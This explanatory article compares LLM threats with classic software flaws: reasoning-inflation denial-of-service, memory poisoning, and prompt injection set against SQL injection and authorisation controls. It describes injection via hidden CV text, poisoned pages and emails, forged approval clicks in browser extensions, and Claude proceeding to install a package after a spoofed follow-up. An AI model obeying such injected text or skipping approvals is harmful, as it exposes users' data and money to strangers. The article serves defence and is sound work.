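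Token limits would restrain ThinkTrap's attacker, who stays within limits on the number of requests. A reply's length is unknown until it has been generated, so the server has to either reserve the maximum number of tokens beforehand or deduct the number used afterwards. Reserving the maximum can turn away a customer whose reply would have been short.

Such limits work poorly against OverThink because the extra tokens count against the person who asked the question. Dana could reach her daily allowance after reading a few poisoned pages, and the limit does not restrict the attacker. A budget for the whole application protects the owner's money, but an attacker who exhausts it shuts down the service for everyone.

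Agents that share a budget can overspend it, because two may both read that a dollar remains and each spend it. In Khan's test, agents overspent an unprotected shared budget in all 30 trials, but never did so when a counter made them take turns. Checking a budget before each call also requires estimating the call's cost. Khan's default method typically reserved several times the actual cost, so it could refuse a call that the budget would have covered.

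A fixed budget is a particular problem for long tasks. In a test with Mistral Small 4, Zhang, Xia and colleagues found that agents completed 13 of 24 tasks under a fixed limit of $0.10, and 22 when the application released more money after verifying progress. With this check, a success message from a looping tool is not enough to release more money. But developers have to define progress for each kind of task, which is easier for a program with tests than for open-ended research.

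The same team combined a spending limit with limits on prompt size, prompt growth and the number of tool calls. The combination stopped all 41 attacks in a test that replayed recordings of them. The growth check usually triggered first, and it interrupted only two of 1,050 benign runs. The team also constructed seven runs to test the individual limits, and designed most of these runs to avoid the growth check. The most expensive cost about 10.5 cents before a limit stopped it. These are good results for a single session, but a popular poisoned tool could add ten cents to the cost of each of thousands of sessions.

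Shortening old results reduces the cost of each later step. In 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed only two when the application deleted those results, but 10 or 11 when it replaced them with short factual summaries. Ordinary code wrote the summaries, so they required no extra model calls.

Fair scheduling divides a server's time among accounts instead of serving requests in order. If one account requests eight long replies, the server can pause some of them to answer other people. This would weaken ThinkTrap's attack on a small server, but not if the attacker opened many accounts. Fair scheduling also doesn't reduce bills, because the server still generates every token eventually. It cannot single out OverThink's load, because that load is spread across honest users.

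Screening is the only defence in the table aimed at the decoy itself. Three existing detectors, including Llama Guard, flagged none of OverThink's text. Kumar and colleagues also had GPT-4o remove irrelevant material from pages before the main model read them. For decoys written to fit a particular page, this returned the amount of reasoning to normal, but accuracy fell from 60% to 30% because the filter removed useful facts too. When a model paraphrased the page, reasoning was at most 1.5 times the normal amount, and accuracy was 40% to 50%. The accuracy figures look unreliable, since the undefended model scored 100% when attacked and only 60% when not attacked.

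None of these limits would catch the attack on Llama Guard, because a refused request costs almost nothing. An operator could instead watch for a sudden rise in refusals of one user's requests and compare that user's prompt template with a clean copy.

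## How the three threats differ from classic software vulnerabilities

Operators used spending limits and fair scheduling long before language models existed, so model denial-of-service may be an old problem with a new name. Security engineers disagree more sharply about whether prompt injection is new. The answer matters because a company can usually remove a familiar kind of flaw with a known remedy, but may have to accept a new one.

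### Slow regular expressions and long replies

The nearest older relative of model denial-of-service is the algorithmic-complexity attack, in which a small input makes a program do an enormous amount of work. Slow regular expressions are a common example. A regular expression is a pattern for searching text, and websites use such patterns to check, for instance, that an email address has the right form. Some matching software tries one way of fitting the text to the pattern, then backs up and tries another if the first fails. If a badly written pattern lets the software divide a run of n letters into groups in any way, it may have to try

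2ⁿ⁻¹

divisions before it can report that the text does not match. For 30 letters that is about 537 million, and each extra letter doubles the number.

Like the regular-expression attack, ThinkTrap's 20-token prompts let an ordinary customer tie up a server with a short text. The regular expression's extra work is unnecessary, because other matching methods reach the same answer in time proportional to the length of the text. A developer can switch to one of them with little effect on honest users. But a model's long reply to a hard mathematics problem may be exactly what the customer wants, and nobody has a reliable way to tell useful reasoning from wasted reasoning in advance.

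The operator can still cap output, which limits the resources a reply can use whatever the prompt contains, even in an attack nobody has thought of yet. Neither of the other two threats has such a simple limit. Model denial-of-service is therefore mostly an old resource-allocation problem. OverThink is its least familiar form, because the model follows text from a stranger's web page and uses up an honest customer's allowance.

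### Stored scripts and stored memories

In both stored cross-site scripting and memory poisoning, saved text does its harm later. Stored cross-site scripting often reaches more people, because a script in a public comment can affect every visitor, while a note planted in an assistant's memory usually affects one account.

The usual remedy, encoding the comment, works because a browser can display a comment without running any code in it. An assistant's memory is useful only if it influences the answers. No encoding would let Dana's assistant use the note about the Rotterdam warehouse but ignore the one about the supplier's bank account, since both are well-formed statements of fact. Even a model that separated instructions from data perfectly would still use the false account number, because it is data. In this respect the note is more like a fraudulent entry in a supplier database than a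 malicious script.

Memory poisoning can also be harder to clean up. A planted script usually stays in the database as the attacker wrote it, so an administrator can search for it. Many memory systems rewrite what they save, so a search for the original text may miss it. Yang and colleagues also found that agents made further copies of planted text.

The way hostile text gets into memory is more like a classic software vulnerability. It is an access control problem, and code can enforce a rule about whether a stranger's document may change a user's account. OpenAI's ban on saving memories in a chat that had used a connector was one such rule, and developers can test it like any other. But the ban did not cover the shared file that Radware used.

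### The NCSC's argument about SQL injection

In a December 2025 post, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called the comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection dangerous because it can lead developers to rely on the wrong protections. In his example, the developer of a recruitment system tells the model to score each CV against the job's requirements, and one candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. As in SQL injection, the program treats data as a command.

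David C accepts that comparison and extends it to cross-site scripting and buffer overflows. But he argues that in all of these older flaws, the machine processes instructions and data differently. A database carries out instructions, while it stores data or uses it in a query. Parameterised queries keep the two separate, so the database can't run anything a visitor types as a command.

A language model has no boundary between instructions and data. It predicts the next token from the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV alike. David C says that spotlighting, training a model to rank instructions, and detecting injections all try to add this distinction to a technology that does not make it. He concludes that it is "very possible" that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can with SQL injection. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true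 nature of AI prompt injection* reports a consensus among experts that the only way to avoid the attack is to stop using language models, a stronger claim than David C makes.

A computer's memory holds only bytes, and nothing in a byte marks it as code or data. Engineers added that boundary later, for example by making the processor refuse to run anything stored in certain regions. Somebody might in principle add a boundary to a model too, so the point about next tokens does not settle the matter alone. Narisetty and colleagues point out that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar. They also cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not separate instructions from data well enough for practical use, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably fixes this.

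A stronger reason for pessimism is that a model is useful only if untrusted text can influence it. A conventional program can print a customer's name on an invoice without the processor running the name as code. When a model scores a CV, the CV has to affect the score, and it is hard to distinguish exactly between text that describes the applicant's merits and text that instructs the model.

David C is similarly pessimistic when he calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy". A programmer could fix the compiler that overwrote the billing file by making it check whether the user was allowed to write there. David C sees no equivalent fix for a model, so a developer should assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call.

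David C also warns that prompt injection may follow the same course as SQL injection. By his account, SQL injection peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites but few sites had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches then led to better defaults. Prompt injection may turn out worse, because developers in that decade already had a complete remedy for SQL injection, and he doubts that prompt injection will ever have one.

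### Testing, attackers and detection

| Flaw | Root cause | Does a patch remove it? | Can a test prove its absence? | Who can launch it? | How do defenders detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | The program builds a query out of user input | Yes, wherever developers apply it | No, but a code review can | Anyone who can submit input | Scanners, code review, unusual queries |
| Prompt injection | The model reads instructions and data as one text | No, though it can close a route or block an action | No | Anyone whose text the application reads | Unusual or failed tool calls, classifiers |
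| Stored cross-site scripting | The site sends saved text to browsers as code | Yes, wherever developers apply it | No, but a code review can | Anyone whose text the site saves | Scanners, searches of saved text |
| Memory poisoning | The application saves untrusted text and later relies on it | Partly, by closing routes into memory | Only for a particular blocked route | Anyone whose text can reach memory | Reviews of saved notes and their sources |
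| Slow regular expression | The matching method repeats work | Yes | No, but analysis of the method can | Anyone who can submit text to the pattern | Spikes in processor time |
| Model denial-of-service | Useful replies can need a lot of computation | No, but caps limit the damage | No, but a cap guarantees a maximum cost per reply | Any user, or the author of a page the model reads | Token counts, delays, bills |

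Testing alone cannot prove that a website is free of SQL injection, but a reviewer can get that assurance from the code's structure by checking that the program sends every query in parameterised form. A model has no comparable structure to check. MITRE's *CWE-1427*, the entry for prompt injection in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, recommends running each test several times, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt, and testing again whenever the model changes. Repeated testing gives a better estimate of how often attacks succeed, but a successful attack may exist even if none succeeds in the tests.

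According to IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, prompt injection needs little technical knowledge because attackers can write it in plain English. That is true of the crude attempts on live websites, but attacks on well-defended products still take skill. Aim Labs spent about three months figuring out how Copilot worked, and Radware's early attempts at ShadowLeak failed.

David C recommends logging enough to detect suspicious activity, possibly including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. He expects attackers to need several attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. Monitoring for failed calls would miss an attacker who first perfects the attack text on his own account.

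### The case for an ordinary authorisation problem

Narisetty and colleagues argue that prompt injection in an agent with tools is "an authorization problem, not a content problem". Hostile text cannot affect a bank account until the agent calls a tool, and ordinary code can decide whether to allow that call. Security engineers have known since the 1970s that such a check, called a reference monitor, must examine every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

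Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reach a similar view after reviewing 89 sources. They treat prompt injection as a way to bypass authorisation. They state that none of the security principles they apply is new, but they consider the combination of problems in an agent to be new. An agent may discover tools as it works, pass tasks to other agents and act on text from strangers.

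Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, take the same approach in guidance for companies. "The model is never the control," they write, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026). They recommend refusing any tool call that no rule allows and limiting an agent's searches to records its user could open.

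The limit on searches works well against the classic confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem using R, the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy arises when

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R,

that is, when the agent opens something that its user may not. In the example given, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. He has no access to the personnel database but the agent does, and checking his permissions before running the search solves the problem.

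The theft of Dana's contracts does not fit this definition. Dana is allowed to open the contracts, and her assistant was using her access rights, so the check would pass and the contracts would still go to the stranger. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) uses a definition that does fit: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." *Silent Egress* (2026) draws the same distinction. An agent cannot reliably tell what the person it serves wanted, whereas a classic confused deputy is unclear about whom it is serving.

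To stop the theft, the application would also have to detect that the stranger's email had prompted the request. Surapani and colleagues propose checking two records at every tool call, one of who delegated authority to whom and another of where the content behind the call came from. CaMeL's tags provide part of the second record. That record is harder to add to an ordinary agent because, as Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor with access only to the tool calls and their results cannot detect how the model used a stranger's text in its reasoning.

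They also acknowledge that checking actions does not prevent misleading summaries, and they call requests in which untrusted text must determine an action the deepest open problem in this area.

### The case for one more form of injection

MITRE classifies prompt injection as a kind of command injection. IBM likewise describes it as similar to SQL injection, differing mainly in its target. Narisetty and colleagues trace the pattern back to telephone networks that carried control tones on the same channel as voices, which let callers forge the tones. The industry responded by moving the signals to a separate channel. From this and similar experience with databases and browsers, they conclude that changing a system's structure works better than trying to recognise hostile input.

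MITRE's example shows when the injection view works. A program asks a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries whose identifiers the user types in. An attacker adds an instruction after one of the identifiers. A line of code that accepts only the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits solves the problem for that program, because a valid identifier has a fixed form.

MITRE rates the cleaning of untrusted input as highly effective. That is right for identifiers but far too optimistic for mail such as EchoLeak's, because a supplier's email has no fixed form. MITRE does say that indirect prompt injection may have a different root cause from the weakness in its entry. Its catalogue also lists the entry among its AI-specific weaknesses, so the classification supports both sides of the debate over whether prompt injection is new.

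According to IBM, some experts prefer another comparison, with social engineering, which is the deception of people. This comparison explains why attacks that look like routine office work succeed. It also suggests a remedy like the one many companies use against fraud, where a second person must approve a large payment because training cannot make every employee immune.

### Residual risk or a fixable design

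David C wants organisations to treat prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after every precaution and somebody has to manage. Ariel Fogel, a researcher with OWASP, called it an "unresolved problem" at a conference (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Mick McNeil, who runs the vendor Deliverance AI, agrees that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*).

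Those who see a fixable design would build much the same system as David C, since both want ordinary code to restrict the model. They disagree about what to do once the restrictions are in place. Suppose Dana's employer wants her assistant to pay invoices. Both sides would add a rule that allows payments only to accounts already in the supplier register. Someone who sees an authorisation problem might then switch the feature on. David C would first ask how much the company could still lose in a successful attack, and would not let the assistant make payments if the company could not bear that loss.

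The expected yearly loss is

n × p × L,

where n is the number of attacks, p the share that succeed and L the loss from each success. With 100 attacks, a 1% success rate and $50,000 lost each time, it is $50,000. A filter that halves the success rate reduces it to $25,000, whereas a rule that limits each loss to $1,000 reduces it to $1,000. The rule is also more dependable, because attackers can raise p by improving their text but cannot talk ordinary code into raising L.

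For now, most companies have to manage a residual risk, even if better designs could remove much of it. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* says no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL and calls the exposure "the architectural cost of usefulness".

Prompt injection is harder to patch than public records of software flaws can make it seem. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in an Amazon tool that lets agents run commands. The tool normally asked for the user's consent, but injected text could set an option that skipped this request. Amazon's remedy, an upgrade to version 0.8.0, can restore the request, but the model may still propose an attacker's command, which the user then has to recognise and refuse.

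CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* listed only 29 flaws under MITRE's prompt-injection entry in November 2026. This count is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because EchoLeak, for example, is classified differently, and many demonstrations never receive an entry.

### Forged clicks in Claude for Chrome

In July 2026 Manifold Security described a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, that was unrelated to how a model reads text. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the extension had nine built-in tasks, including ones that read the user's Gmail, calendar and latest Google document. It started a task when the user clicked a particular button on claude.ai. Any other extension that could run code on that site could create the button and simulate the click. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this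 record.

By default, the user had to approve the task before Claude read anything. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 under the default setting and 9.6 with "Act without asking" on.

Manifold classed this as indirect prompt injection, which stretches the term because Anthropic had written all nine prompts and the attacker only chose which one to start. The flaw is better described as a classic confused deputy, in which an extension with access to Gmail acts on behalf of another extension that may not have that access. The attack worked the same way with three Claude models. Manifold proposed a one-line fix to reject simulated clicks, and a simple test could confirm that the extension ignored them.

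Even an easy fix doesn't protect users until the company releases it. Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, then closed the report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report. The Hacker News examined the extension's code eight releases later and found the check still missing. No patch was available by 14 July.

Other agent software has had flaws that bypass the model. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes how attackers could supply data in the format of a tool call and the software would run the tool without involving the model, so even a model with perfect resistance to injection would not have helped. Google and Vercel released patches, and AWS fixed its hosted service by rejecting tool calls supplied from outside. A similar shortcut remained in AWS's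 open-source code on 5 August.

A flaw in Claude's Dispatch feature, which lets users send tasks from their phones to Claude on their computers, combined a classic software vulnerability with a weakness in the model's behavior. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026), the company Forever Security found that a hostile browser extension could send Claude instructions as if the user had typed them. Claude hesitated to install an unfamiliar software package, but went ahead after a follow-up message in the user's voice. The approval buttons appeared on a web page that the extension controlled, so its script clicked them. Anthropic could fix the approval step by showing the buttons only in the desktop app, where the extension couldn't reach them, but no patch could guarantee that Claude would keep refusing the package.
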